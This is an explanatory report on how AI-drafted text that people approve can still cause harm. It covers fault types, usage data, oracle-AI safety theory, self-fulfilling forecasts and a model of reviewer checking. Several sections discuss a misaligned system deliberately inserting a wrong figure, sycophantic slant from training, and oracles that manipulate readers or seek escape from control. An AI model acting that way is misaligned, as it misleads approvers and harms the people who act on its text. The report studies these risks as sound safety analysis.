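# How AI-written text that humans approve can still cause harm

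## What an approval gate is and what passes through it

An approval gate is a step where a person accepts, edits or rejects an AI system's output before anyone uses it. Offices, newsrooms and software teams use these gates for AI-written emails, reports and code, usually so that a person can catch mistakes and someone stays accountable for what goes out.

A gated agent is an AI system whose output has no outside effect until a person approves it. It can't send a message, run a command or move money on its own, because its effectors (direct means of acting) are either missing or locked behind the approval gate. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, has no effectors. A gated agent affects the outside world through people who read what it wrote, believe some of it and act. This can cause harm even when a careful person has read the text and nobody involved asked for anything that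 looked dangerous. How often that happens, and how bad it could get, depends on what people catch or miss at the gate.

### One email, from draft to effect

Suppose a tenant writes to her housing association to ask how much notice she must give before moving out. A gated agent drafts a reply saying that she must give two months' notice in writing, and attaches the form. A housing officer reads the draft, changes the greeting and presses send. The officer is the approver, the person who decides at the gate. The effector, a mail server, acts only after this approval and delivers the message as it would any other. The tenant is the recipient. She reads the reply, signs a lease elsewhere and gives two months' notice. Her contract requires three, so she owes a month's rent on a flat she has left.

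The AI system's part ended with the draft, and the officer approved only the email, not the loss of rent. That loss came weeks later, when the tenant, who had no part in the approval, acted on the email. The same email could have done no damage if the tenant had phoned to check or had already planned to stay until the autumn.

In everyday use, one person often has more than one of these roles. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a cover letter and pastes the result into a job application is both the user and the approver. Pasting the text is the approval gate, even though there is no button marked "approve".

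### Approving an action and approving content

AI systems that can act on a computer often ask permission before taking an action such as deleting a file. The approver may not know what the file was for, or may click yes out of habit, but they can see from the request what will happen, and it happens as soon as they agree.

Deciding whether a report is fit to send is harder. Sending it is nearly harmless in itself, so any harm depends on what readers later do with it, and the approver has to guess at that.

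A company can require a second signature for listed actions, such as payments above a certain sum or deletions from a live database, but it can't list harmful content in the same way, because a harmful email and a harmless one may go to the same address and differ by one digit. Content can also be harder to correct. An administrator can often restore a deleted file from a backup, whereas a corrected report reaches only some of the people who read the first version, and some of those will already have acted on it.

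The distinction between approving an action and approving content isn't always clear. Running a script is an action, but the person approving it is judging content, because what the script does depends on its text. Someone approving an invoice payment can see the sum and the payee, but may be relying on an AI-written summary of why the money is due. If that summary is wrong, the approver understands exactly what the action is and still makes a bad decision.

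Content can have an effect in three places. The first is the approver, as in the invoice example. The approver reads a draft before deciding whether to approve it, so a manager who rejects a memo recommending that the firm drop a project may still think less of the project afterward. Strictly speaking, this is an exception to the rule that a gated agent has no effect before approval.

Human recipients are the second and most familiar place that approved text goes. They include institutions as well as individual readers. For example, a figure from an approved report can end up in a budget and then be used in decisions by people who never saw the report.

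Approved text also goes to computers. Some run it, as with code or spreadsheet formulas, and others read it. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a study of gatekeeping decisions by language models, describes email agents that manage and answer messages through a mail service's programming interface, so the only reader of an approved email may be an AI agent. Approved text can also affect computers more slowly, through training. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, point out that the public web is the largest source of training text for language models. The text that today's models write and people publish therefore shapes the style and conventions of later models.

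### Four kinds of fault

A single document can go wrong in ways that call for different kinds of checking. Suppose a hospital's purchasing department asks a gated agent for a two-page report comparing two suppliers of surgical gloves. The head of purchasing must approve the report before it goes to the finance committee.

On the first page, Supplier A's offer runs until 31 June, but June has only thirty days. This is a surface fault, which an attentive reader can spot from the text alone. Misspellings and columns that don't add up are also surface faults.

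Further down, the price of A's gloves appears as €4.10 a box, but in A's quotation it is €4.70. €4.10 looks plausible, so the approver will notice the error only by opening the quotation or by knowing the glove market well. Like the error in the tenant's notice period, this is a substantive fault, meaning a wrong fact, rule or inference that shows only when someone checks it against a source or expert knowledge.

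Supplier A's gloves also contain latex, and the hospital has a policy of buying latex-free gloves, but the report doesn't mention latex. This is an omission, meaning the text leaves out something the recipient needed. Checking every sentence against its source wouldn't reveal it, since every sentence could be true. The approver has to know already what the report should include.

Last year each supplier delivered 96 of its 100 orders on time. In the report, A "delivered 96% of orders on time" and B "missed its deadline on 4% of orders". Both statements are correct, but a committee member skimming the page will probably lean towards A. This is slant, a choice of emphasis, tone or framing that influences readers without stating anything false.

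Of the four problems, the impossible date is the easiest to catch and the least likely to matter, because the committee would ask for the correct one. The price, the missing latex and the framing all make A more likely to win the contract. Errors that are easy to catch can still be serious, though. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can be obvious from the text and still kill someone if nobody looks. An approver who reads a draft once for sense and spelling has checked for only one of the four problems, the impossible date.

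Whether something counts as an omission depends on what the recipient knows, so leaving out the latex would not be an omission if the committee already knew about it. If the agent had described one late delivery by B but left out a similar one by A, that would be both an omission and a slant. The approver's expertise doesn't change the category of a fault, so the wrong price is a substantive fault even if the head of purchasing remembers the right one.

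### Where a fault comes from

The €4.10 figure could have got into the report by accident, perhaps because the model misread a poor scan or took the number from the wrong row of a price list.

It could also come from training. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and this can give a model a habit of agreeing with whoever is asking. If the head of purchasing mentioned in her request that she had always liked Supplier A, such a habit would tend to produce a draft that favours A.

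Or the system could be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It could then have written the wrong price deliberately, because a contract with A serves one of those aims.

The approver sees the same four characters whether the fault is accidental, the result of a trained tendency, or deliberate. The differences show up only across many drafts. Accidental faults favour A in some drafts and B in others, and an organisation can estimate how common they are by checking a random sample. A trained tendency pushes in the same direction each time. Its effect on one report may be too slight to justify rejecting the draft, but repeated in thousands of reports, at every firm that uses the same model, it could shift a good deal of business from some suppliers to others without any approver making an obvious mistake. A random sample is much weaker evidence about deliberate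 faults, because when and where they appear depends on the system's aims and need not follow any pattern that the sample would pick up.

Nearly all published measurements concern accidental errors and tendencies that models acquired in training. Experimenters plant errors that resemble honest mistakes and count how many the reviewers let through, or they record how ordinary models slant a text without being asked. The share of faulty items that approvers let through is their miss rate. A miss rate measured on accidental errors probably understates how much approvers would miss from a system that chose its faults, and most of the existing work on such systems is argument rather than measurement.

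### How much everyday text AI drafts

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest primary study of what people ask a chatbot to do. It used an automated classifier on a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. By July 2025, around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, and less than 30% of all messages were for work. Writing was the most common use at work and, according to a Harvard summary of the study, made up 40% of work-related messages. Writing for work was therefore roughly a tenth of all messages, not counting personal writing such as letters.

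About two-thirds of those writing requests asked the model to edit, critique or summarise existing text. Many approvers are therefore reviewing a reworked version of their own writing. That might make a wrong fact easier to notice and a small change of emphasis harder to notice, though usage data can't show whether it does.

The user base has grown a great deal since. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported in September that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. This figure includes people who use its products for any purpose, so it is an upper limit on the number who draft text with them in a given week. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. The company's public usage figures, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), cover only accounts that individuals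 generally manage themselves. They exclude enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI expects them to understate business use.

Microsoft's data fill some of that gap. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts that people typed into the company's office assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. In an earlier sample, from June to September 2025, requests to refine existing content rose from under 22% of prompts to 28.5%, while requests for information fell from 38% to 33%. Both samples cover only the chat window and exclude what people did with Copilot directly in a document or email, where much of the drafting may well happen.

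Survey results are similar. Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and that 51% of AI users used it for writing and editing, so roughly a quarter of the workforce used it for those tasks. In a later Gallup article, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users said they now spend less time writing. *Need or Reputation?* cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. These findings don't show whether workers spend any of the saved time checking the drafts.

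Other researchers estimate how much published text came from a model. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025. After correcting for the detection software's errors, they estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites, typically those of small businesses and local organisations, and 11.6% on the most central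 ones.

Detection software can't show whether a person read the text before it was published. Several people almost certainly read a United Nations press release before it goes out, but a page on a website that hardly anyone links to may have been published without anyone reading it, and so without an approval gate.

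## Theory: how answers alone can change the world

Long before offices used AI to draft emails, researchers argued about whether an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, would be safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the argument. Most participants imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human, but their reasoning is still relevant to ordinary approved text because an oracle, like a gated agent, affects the world through its readers.

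### Oracles and tools

Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg analysed the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They start from the premises that there is no strong reason to think machine intelligence must stop at the human level, and that a machine well beyond that level would have great power to direct the future towards its goals, which might be flawed. Without effectors, the machine can act only through its answers, but people read those answers, and a clever enough system could exploit their psychological weaknesses. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be potentially dangerous.

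*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of its objections was that the institute always pictured an oracle as an agent locked in a box. Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", modelled on Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user follows it or asks for another. The program has no goal that depends on which route the user takes.

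Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, tools and agents. Both first calculate which action scores highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user the result and how it got there, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky's case depends on programmers being able to separate these steps, as they can in nearly all existing software. It also depends on neither of the tool's steps being an instruction to bring anything about, which would leave no reason to expect deception. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but in his view only by accident.

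Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Part of the reply concerns the second step, showing the user the result. A plan better than any human could devise would contain far more than a person can read, so the system has to select what to tell the user, and its designers have to give it a rule for doing so. If the rule favours explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs about what will happen, a self-fulfilling explanation would score well, because what happens depends partly on what the user is told. If the rule instead favours good outcomes, a false explanation could score well, provided the user's reaction to it led to something the rule counts as good.

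Yudkowsky also doubted that users could check the answers. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. Yudkowsky reports having thought a good deal about what people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" made by an AI, but having made little progress in stating it precisely.

Karnofsky was right that searching and scoring don't by themselves require deceit, as navigation software has shown. But the first premise fits today's language models badly. When a model drafts a report, the approver gets the text, perhaps with some reasoning that the same model wrote, rather than a table of scored options and a separate summary. The approver can't independently see what the model considered and left out. Yudkowsky's objection is harder to dismiss, but it assumes the system is rewarded for what happens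 after someone reads the answer. Later researchers worked out exactly how the objection depends on that reward by studying forecasts, the simplest kind of answer.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the repayments harder to meet, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they aim to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) lists documented cases, including the property site Zillow, whose published price estimates affect what houses sell for.

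*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the idea to work in the 1950s by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. They asked whether a published forecast could be correct if the people it described would read it and react. They concluded that it often can, if the forecaster allows for the reaction in advance.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that some event will happen, and f(p) is the event's actual probability once people have read the forecast. If nobody reacts, f(p) is the same for every p. If people do react, the forecast is right only when f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Here it is a self-confirming forecast, because publishing it produces the probability it states. If f is continuous (has no jumps), at least one fixed point exists. There may be several, in which case more than one forecast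 would be correct.

How much f varies with p depends on who hears the prediction. A forecast in an obscure newsletter changes almost nothing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), another survey, discusses performative power, a measure of how far a firm can move people through its predictions. It notes that firms with a lot of this power can steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for themselves. This can happen even if no AI system has aims of its own.

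### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose a newspaper asks an AI system for the probability that customers of a bank will rush to withdraw their money this month. An editor approves the figure before the paper prints it. If the figure is below 0.5, most customers stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.10. If it is 0.5 or more, many customers try to withdraw their money and the probability of a run is 0.98.

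Two forecasts are fixed points, meaning they are exactly right if printed. If the paper prints 0.10, the probability of a run is 0.10, and if it prints 0.98, the probability is 0.98.

They don't earn the same score, however. A common way to score forecasts is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever then happened. Lower is better. The expected losses are:

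- for a forecast of 0.10: −(0.10 × ln 0.10 + 0.90 × ln 0.90) ≈ 0.325
- for a forecast of 0.98: −(0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02) ≈ 0.098

The forecast that causes the run has less than a third of the expected loss, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. If developers reward a system for accuracy and it accounts for how customers will react, its best choice is 0.98.

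The editor can check the forecast thoroughly and find no error. If the paper prints forecasts of 0.98 for a hundred banks like this one, about 98 of them will have runs, and the system will have an excellent record. The number is neither a surface fault nor a substantive one, and the article needn't omit or slant anything, since it could state openly that the forecast may itself cause withdrawals. To prevent the harm, the editor would have to ask what customers will do after reading the number, and know enough about them to answer. An editor who did ask could choose not to print it, which is an advantage of having an approval gate. But withholding a correct warning about a bank looks a lot like a cover-up, so an editor might feel obliged to publish.

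Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe, as long as the forecast can't affect the result. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the forecast can affect the result. In its bank-run example, the probability of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the fixed points, where the forecast matches the probability it produces, are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 have the same expected log loss, about 0.325. But the lowest expected loss, calculated from the paper's formula, is about 0.252, and it comes from publishing roughly 0.97, which produces a run with a probability of about 0.94. Exaggerating the risk makes a run more likely, and up to a point the more predictable outcome lowers the loss by more than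 the slight inaccuracy raises it.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which the honest report is the only best report), there are cases where only one forecast is self-confirming and another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. They also proved that the gap between the forecast and the true probability is at most L_f × L_G / γ, where L_f measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, and L_G and γ describe the steepness and curvature of the scoring rule. If the forecast's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes this gap as small as desired for yes-or-no events, but not for events with three or more possible outcomes. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

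An approver with a long record of similar forecasts could notice an error of that size. But correcting it would only lower the forecast from 0.97 to 0.90, and the bank would probably still have a run.

Self-defeating predictions also cause trouble. An engineer who asks an oracle which bridges are likely to fail hopes that someone will repair them and so make the prediction wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about risk questions in general. Scoring the oracle on accuracy would penalise it for warnings that led people to prevent the failure.

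### From "could" to "would"

A system could therefore score better by causing harm. It would choose the harmful forecast, 0.98, for that reason only if it represents the fact that people will read its forecast, predicts their reaction, and selects the forecast by the score it will get after they react.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call an oracle "consequence-aware" if it takes the effects of its own prediction into account and "consequence-blind" if it doesn't. In their example, developers train an oracle on historical data, which contain no case in which the oracle's own prediction changed the result. A blind system and an aware one could therefore fit the data equally well and begin to differ only after release. Hudson and Treutlein think that a fully blind oracle would be the safest, but that it is unlikely to arise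 by default and nobody knows how to make training more likely to produce one.

A good reply to this is that in ordinary training on past text, a model predicts words that someone has already written. Its prediction can't change those words, so training never rewards it for influencing anything. The post *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* suggests that training on historical data could produce a system that adjusts its forecast to match the world but doesn't search for forecasts that would make the world easier to predict.

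Such a system can still cause a bank run, but only by luck. Suppose it starts with a provisional forecast of 0.3, calculates that printing 0.3 would make the probability of a run 0.10, revises its answer to 0.10, and stops there. If it had started from 0.6, it would have stopped at 0.98. According to the same post, the fixed point it reaches depends on its starting point and on the details of the procedure.

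Repeated retraining can have the same effect without any reasoning about readers. Perdomo and colleagues studied developers who repeatedly release a model, collect data from the world it has influenced, and train a new model on those data. They call a model performatively stable if this process would return the same model. They proved that retraining converges on a stable model when the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the population. The newspaper example violates the last condition because customers' behaviour changes abruptly when the forecast crosses 0.5. A newspaper that began with low forecasts would keep printing 0.10, while one that began with high forecasts would keep printing 0.98, and each newspaper's data would support its forecast.

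After ordinary training, developers also train chatbots on people's ratings. A rating is a person's reaction to a text, so this later stage rewards answers for their effect on a reader. The claim that training never rewards influence is therefore false for the systems that now draft emails and reports. But the rewarded effect is small and immediate, on one person who has just read one answer, and a habit of pleasing raters is very different from planning a bank run. The theory doesn't predict whether that habit would extend to effects on people who read the text weeks later.

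Experiments on this are few and small. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) used a toy environment that gave models an incentive to influence outcomes through their predictions. Models trained on a zero-sum objective, under which one forecaster's gain is another's loss, didn't learn to influence outcomes. The same training also removed the behaviour from a model that already had it, faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive did. These results show that simple models can learn and unlearn the behaviour, but not whether the large language models people use for work can.

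### Two designs for a safer oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which an oracle has unlimited intelligence, its reward is highest if it escapes human control, and some answer exists that would lead people to release it. They then looked for designs that would give useful answers anyway.

A counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. Before each question, a random process decides whether to hide the answer. Usually it doesn't, and the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read the answer. Occasionally, say once in a hundred questions, the process hides the answer permanently. An automated system later compares the hidden answer with what happened in the world and assigns a reward.

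The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the quantity being predicted, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. The system is rewarded only for hidden answers, which can't influence anyone, so it does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the system has no incentive to influence the world in which people read the answer, because that world has no effect on the reward.

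Suppose the probability of a run is also 0.10 if the newspaper prints no forecast. A counterfactual oracle would then answer 0.10, the paper would print it, customers would stay calm, and the forecast would be correct. The design also suits questions about risk, since the engineer wants to know which bridges will fail if nobody gets a warning.

This method has several drawbacks. The system learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, it learns nothing from the other 99. If a hidden answer is a warning about a bridge, nobody sees it, and the bridge may fall. An automated system must also be able to settle the question later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if doctors test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden.

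Another drawback is that the answer describes a world slightly different from the one its readers live in. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if the prediction was hidden. If it was published, investors and customers reacted, and the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the trained network predicts 6, and after publication the company makes 7.8. Training reduced the network's error to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

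People would also find it hard to keep an answer hidden. Hudson and Treutlein expect that users who didn't get an answer would ask again in different words, and the second answer would influence the outcome used to score the first. They also imagine two companies, each with its own counterfactual oracle, asking about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, and together they can still arrive at a self-confirming forecast.

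Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the system can say. People list answers they are confident are safe, and the system picks one. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. Its reward must depend only on the current question, since otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

People do read these answers, so this design doesn't solve the newspaper's problem. If the paper asks whether there will be a run, and customers treat "yes" like a high forecast, "yes" will be correct 98% of the time and "no" 90% of the time. A system that maximised its chance of being right, and accounted for customers' reaction, would say yes, and that one bit of output would be enough to cause the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the general point that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where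 giving an answer makes an unlikely outcome likely. They recommend questions where the best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

Restricting a system to short answers makes it less useful. A system limited to five bits can choose among 32 answers, and choosing among 1,024 takes ten bits. Two five-bit systems could each supply half of a ten-bit answer, but this is safe only if someone can verify the first half before asking for the second, because two harmless halves might be dangerous together. A short email carries hundreds of bits, so nobody could list all the emails that a housing association might need and certify each one in advance.

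Neither design, then, suits the work that gated agents mostly do. A machine can score a forecast without anyone reading it, because the forecast eventually proves right or wrong, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge a draft email to a tenant without somebody reading it.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) returned to something like Karnofsky's hope. It proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to explain observations rather than take actions to please or imitate people. A world model generates theories that could account for the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the answer should reflect all of them. Bengio later founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

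Such a system is appealing because its developers train it to report the correct probability given the data and the question, which should leave it less room to choose. But the newspaper's question has two correct answers, and the system could truthfully give either. People would have to ask more exact questions. The answer to "How likely is a run if the paper prints nothing?" is 0.10, and the answer to "How likely is a run if the paper prints 0.98?" is 0.98. With both answers, the editor can see what publication would do, but only if somebody thinks to ask both questions.

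Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. For text that humans approve, it would estimate the harm from sending an email or publishing a report, which is the hardest part of a human approver's job. How well this would work depends on whether a system can reliably predict readers' reactions without using those predictions to shape its own answers. Hudson and Treutlein's doubts about getting a consequence-blind system from ordinary training apply here too.

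### Following a plan

People often want a gated agent to produce a plan, such as a budget, a treatment schedule or a piece of code. Some people think an oracle is no different from an agent if its users carry out its plans, because the users have become its effectors, and the strong version of this view is that an oracle is safe only if everyone ignores it.

The strong version goes too far. A powerful agent is dangerous because it selects its outputs for their results. If people changed how they planned to respond, it would change its output to get the same result. An oracle whose answers depend only on what is true would keep its answer the same. It gives a distiller and an arsonist the same boiling point for ethanol. People who act on that figure cause many different results, but the oracle didn't select any of them.

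Plans and self-confirming forecasts are different. In Karnofsky's own description, a tool first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, then displays it. The tool has therefore selected the plan for its predicted results before anyone sees it. If the measure leaves out something important, the plan may sacrifice it. Displaying the plan protects users only as far as they can see what it would do. An early commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* made roughly the right distinction: driving directions are probably fine, but a big, complicated plan that people follow without understanding it could produce results that none of them intended. The commenter added that most of the benefit of very capable AI would come from such plans.

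Steven Byrnes defended oracles on different grounds in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019). Byrnes addressed the economic objection that even if someone could build a safe oracle, others would build agents, because an AI system that acts for itself gets more done. Byrnes replied that society will have to agree to limit dangerous AI at some point, and that a rule allowing AI systems only to put text on a screen would be simpler to state and easier for outsiders to check than a rule limiting an agent's impact. Byrnes assumed that someone had already solved the problem of getting honest, non-manipulative answers. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post had errors and no longer reflected their thinking.

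Developers have since built and sold agents, much as the economic argument predicted. Critics who commented on Byrnes's post raised a second problem. Even where the rule holds, people can remain formally in charge of decisions but have little practical effect on them. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post in 2012 described how this happens in everyday work. The administrator writes a program that answers some question and, once it has done so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

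## Theory: how much a reviewer can be expected to catch

A self-fulfilling forecast can pass any amount of checking. Most faulty drafts contain more ordinary errors, such as a wrong price or date, that anyone would find by looking long enough. How many of these errors get past an approval gate depends on how long the reviewer looks, and a sensible reviewer looks longer when errors are common or could do serious harm.

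*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) turns this into a small mathematical model. Bernard Koopman worked out the mathematics in a confidential 1946 report on search, written for the US Navy, and Koopman (1957) published a reworked version of the part on how best to allocate limited search effort.

### A model of checking

Suppose the hospital's report on surgical gloves contains one wrong price, and the head of purchasing starts looking for mistakes. Let k be the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

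1 − exp(−V/k)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If k is 5, the chance is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. The formula describes someone who looks steadily with no idea where the fault is, so that each minute offers the same chance of finding a fault they haven't found yet. The chance of having found it never quite reaches 100%.

At some point it makes sense to stop. Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty, R the minutes it takes to repair a fault, and c the minutes that a missed fault costs later, whoever has to spend them. Catching a fault saves c − R minutes. In the first minute of checking, the chance of catching one is roughly q/k, so that minute saves about q(c − R)/k minutes on average. This is more than the one minute it costs only if

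q > k / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, k is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so a missed fault takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer should approve them without checking. If more are faulty, the best checking time is k × ln(q/threshold). When 10% of drafts are faulty, this is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes.

After 12 minutes the reviewer has caught about 92% of the faults, and undetected faulty drafts make up 0.85% of all drafts. This equals the threshold because the reviewer stops when the remaining risk is so low that checking wouldn't have been worth starting.

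*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) finds a similar threshold. Once checking takes more than a certain amount of effort, it is never the best choice, which leaves a reader to either trust the AI's answer or ignore it. An approver can likewise reject a draft unread, but the checking model doesn't include that option.

### Trusting the system too much

The formula for the best checking time needs q, and reviewers rarely know it. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes that only 1% are. The same formula now gives 5 × ln(1.18), or about 50 seconds. In that time the reviewer catches only 15% of the faults, and about 8.5% of all drafts go out faulty. For 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, the two reviewers compare as follows:

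| | Believes 10% are faulty (correct) | Believes 1% are faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking time per draft | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Faulty drafts caught | 92 | 15 |
| Faulty drafts sent out | 8 | 85 |
| Hours spent checking and repairing | 221 | 16 |
| Hours lost later to missed faults | 85 | 847 |
| Total hours | 306 | 864 |

Anyone who measured only the reviewers' time would prefer the second reviewer, who gets through the pile in 16 hours. The other 847 hours probably fall on people in other departments or outside the organisation, who may never connect them with the approval. The mistaken belief causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. In Lijo's general formula, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m causes a loss of k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as they still do some checking.

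Overestimating the error rate does much less damage. A reviewer who assumed every draft was faulty would spend about 24 minutes on each and let through roughly one faulty draft in the thousand. The net loss from the extra checking would be 7 minutes per draft.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people start from the error rate they are told and adjust it as they see the system get answers right or wrong. If they keep seeing correct answers, the stated rate gradually influences them less. In that theory, an explanation after each answer shows people whether it was right. Approvers get much poorer feedback, because they learn only about the faults they catch and the ones that come back as complaints. The 50-second reviewer finds 15 faults in 1,000 drafts, or 1.5%, which isn't far from the 1% they expected. A reviewer who believed the rate was 0.8% wouldn't check at all, so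 they would find no faults that might change their mind.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, since an experimenter can control both how often the drafts are wrong and what the reviewer is told about them. Each draft was a short brief giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from financial filings too recent to be in the AI models' training data. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped.

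The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs are faulty.

In the main comparison, the reviewer checked the same 40 briefs, 12 of them (30%) faulty, under different instructions. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer passed no wrong figures. When they gave a rate of 3%, it checked about 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief on average, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it checked none. It passed a wrong figure in 9 briefs, or 22.5% of all the briefs and three-quarters of the faulty ones. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but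 added 135 minutes of losses from missed errors.

The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed errors because it hadn't looked. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

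The formula also did badly in predicting that checking time would rise gradually with the error rate. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews, switching from nothing to everything somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. No errors got through when it checked everything, because nine lookups always exposed the error, whereas the model predicts that a few will always get through.

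The experiment therefore supports the claim about over-trust better than it supports the exact formulas. It also involved a single AI model that was given the time losses in writing. Few office workers know how many minutes they would lose to a missed error, and the experiment can't show how they would behave.

### Better systems and careless approval

Suppose the hospital switches to a better AI system and the share of faulty drafts drops from 10% to 2%. A reviewer who knows this will cut their checking time from 12 minutes per draft to about 4, and 8.5 faulty drafts per 1,000 will still go out. If the share had risen to 30% instead, the reviewer would have spent 18 minutes on each draft, and the same number would have gone out. As Lijo puts it, a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner". Fewer than 8.5 per 1,000 go out only when the error rate drops below 0.85%, where the reviewer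 stops checking and every faulty draft goes out.

The number of faulty drafts that go out stays exactly constant only if the reviewer decides in advance how long to look. If they stop at the first fault they find, slightly more faulty drafts go out as the system improves, rising from 6.0 per 1,000 at a 30% error rate to 7.7 at 10% and 8.4 at 2%.

Making faults easier to find reduces the number sent out. If the report linked each price to the supplier's quotation and this halved k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42% and about 4 faulty drafts per 1,000 would go out instead of 8.5. Making the consequences of a missed fault more serious has a similar effect, but only if the reviewer bears them.

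Reviewers often don't bear all the consequences of the faults they miss. A housing officer who sends the wrong notice period, for example, doesn't pay the tenant's extra month of rent. Suppose a missed fault takes up ten hours of people's time in total, but only one hour of the reviewer's. The reviewer's threshold for checking is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. With 10% of drafts faulty, they have no reason of their own to check anything, even if they know the error rate, and all 100 faulty drafts in the thousand go out.

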